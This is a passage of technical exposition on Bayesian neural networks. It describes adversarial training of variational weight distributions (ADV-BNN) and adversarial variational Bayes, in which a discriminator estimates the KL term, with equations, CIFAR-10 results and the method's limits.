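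An adversary can also change the inputs during training. In *ADV-BNN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) combine variational inference with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. For each training image, they look for a small alteration that lowers the average log likelihood over draws from $q$, then update $q$ on the altered image. The KL term from the prior stays in the objective.

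When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.035, the method classified 45.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 31.1% for adversarial training with fixed weights. On unaltered images, their accuracies were 79.7% and 80.3%, respectively. Learned weight noise without adversarial training gave no protection.

These experiments measured accuracy under attack. The objective no longer targets an ordinary posterior, because the adversary alters the images in response to $q$ and leaves no fixed dataset to condition on. Liu and colleagues also multiplied the KL term by 1/50 on two of their three datasets, which further separates the learned noise from any stated prior.

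### A discriminator in place of a density

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger introduced adversarial variational Bayes in 2017 for models with hidden variables, but the same idea applies to weights. The method keeps the ordinary Bayesian target and can estimate the KL term for implicit distributions, such as those from hypernetworks that aren't invertible.

The method trains a discriminator to tell weights drawn from $q$ from weights drawn from the prior. If it sees equal numbers of both and minimises cross-entropy, its best possible output, expressed as log odds, is

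$$T^*(w)=\log q(w)-\log p(w).$$

For example, if $q$ is nine times as dense as the prior at some setting of the weights, the best discriminator gives a 90% probability that the setting came from $q$. The log odds are $\log 9$, or 2.2 nats. Averaging $T^*$ over draws from $q$ gives the KL divergence, so the evidence lower bound becomes

$$\mathbb E_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D\mid w)-T^*(w)\big].$$

Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting $q$ to raise this estimate. When adjusting $q$, we can hold the function $T^*$ fixed, because the average gradient of $\log q(w)$ with respect to the parameters of $q$ is zero.

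With a perfect discriminator, this is exact variational inference over a flexible family, which can include correlations and several peaks. A real discriminator becomes unreliable when $q$ and the prior hardly overlap. At a log ratio of 50 nats, the discriminator's correct output is within about $2\times10^{-22}$ of certainty, and no realistic number of draws could train it to distinguish this from a ratio of 500 nats. Approximate posteriors over large networks often have KL divergences much larger than that.

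Mescheder and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing $q$ with a normal distribution $r$ that has the same mean and variances, and using the known density of $r$ for the rest:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{q(w)}\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{r(w)}\right]+\mathbb E_{q(w)}\left[\log\frac{r(w)}{p(w)}\right].$$

The discriminator then has to estimate only the first term, which is usually much smaller. But if $q$ produces weights only on a low-dimensional surface, that term is infinite, and the finite estimate depends on the discriminator's size and training.
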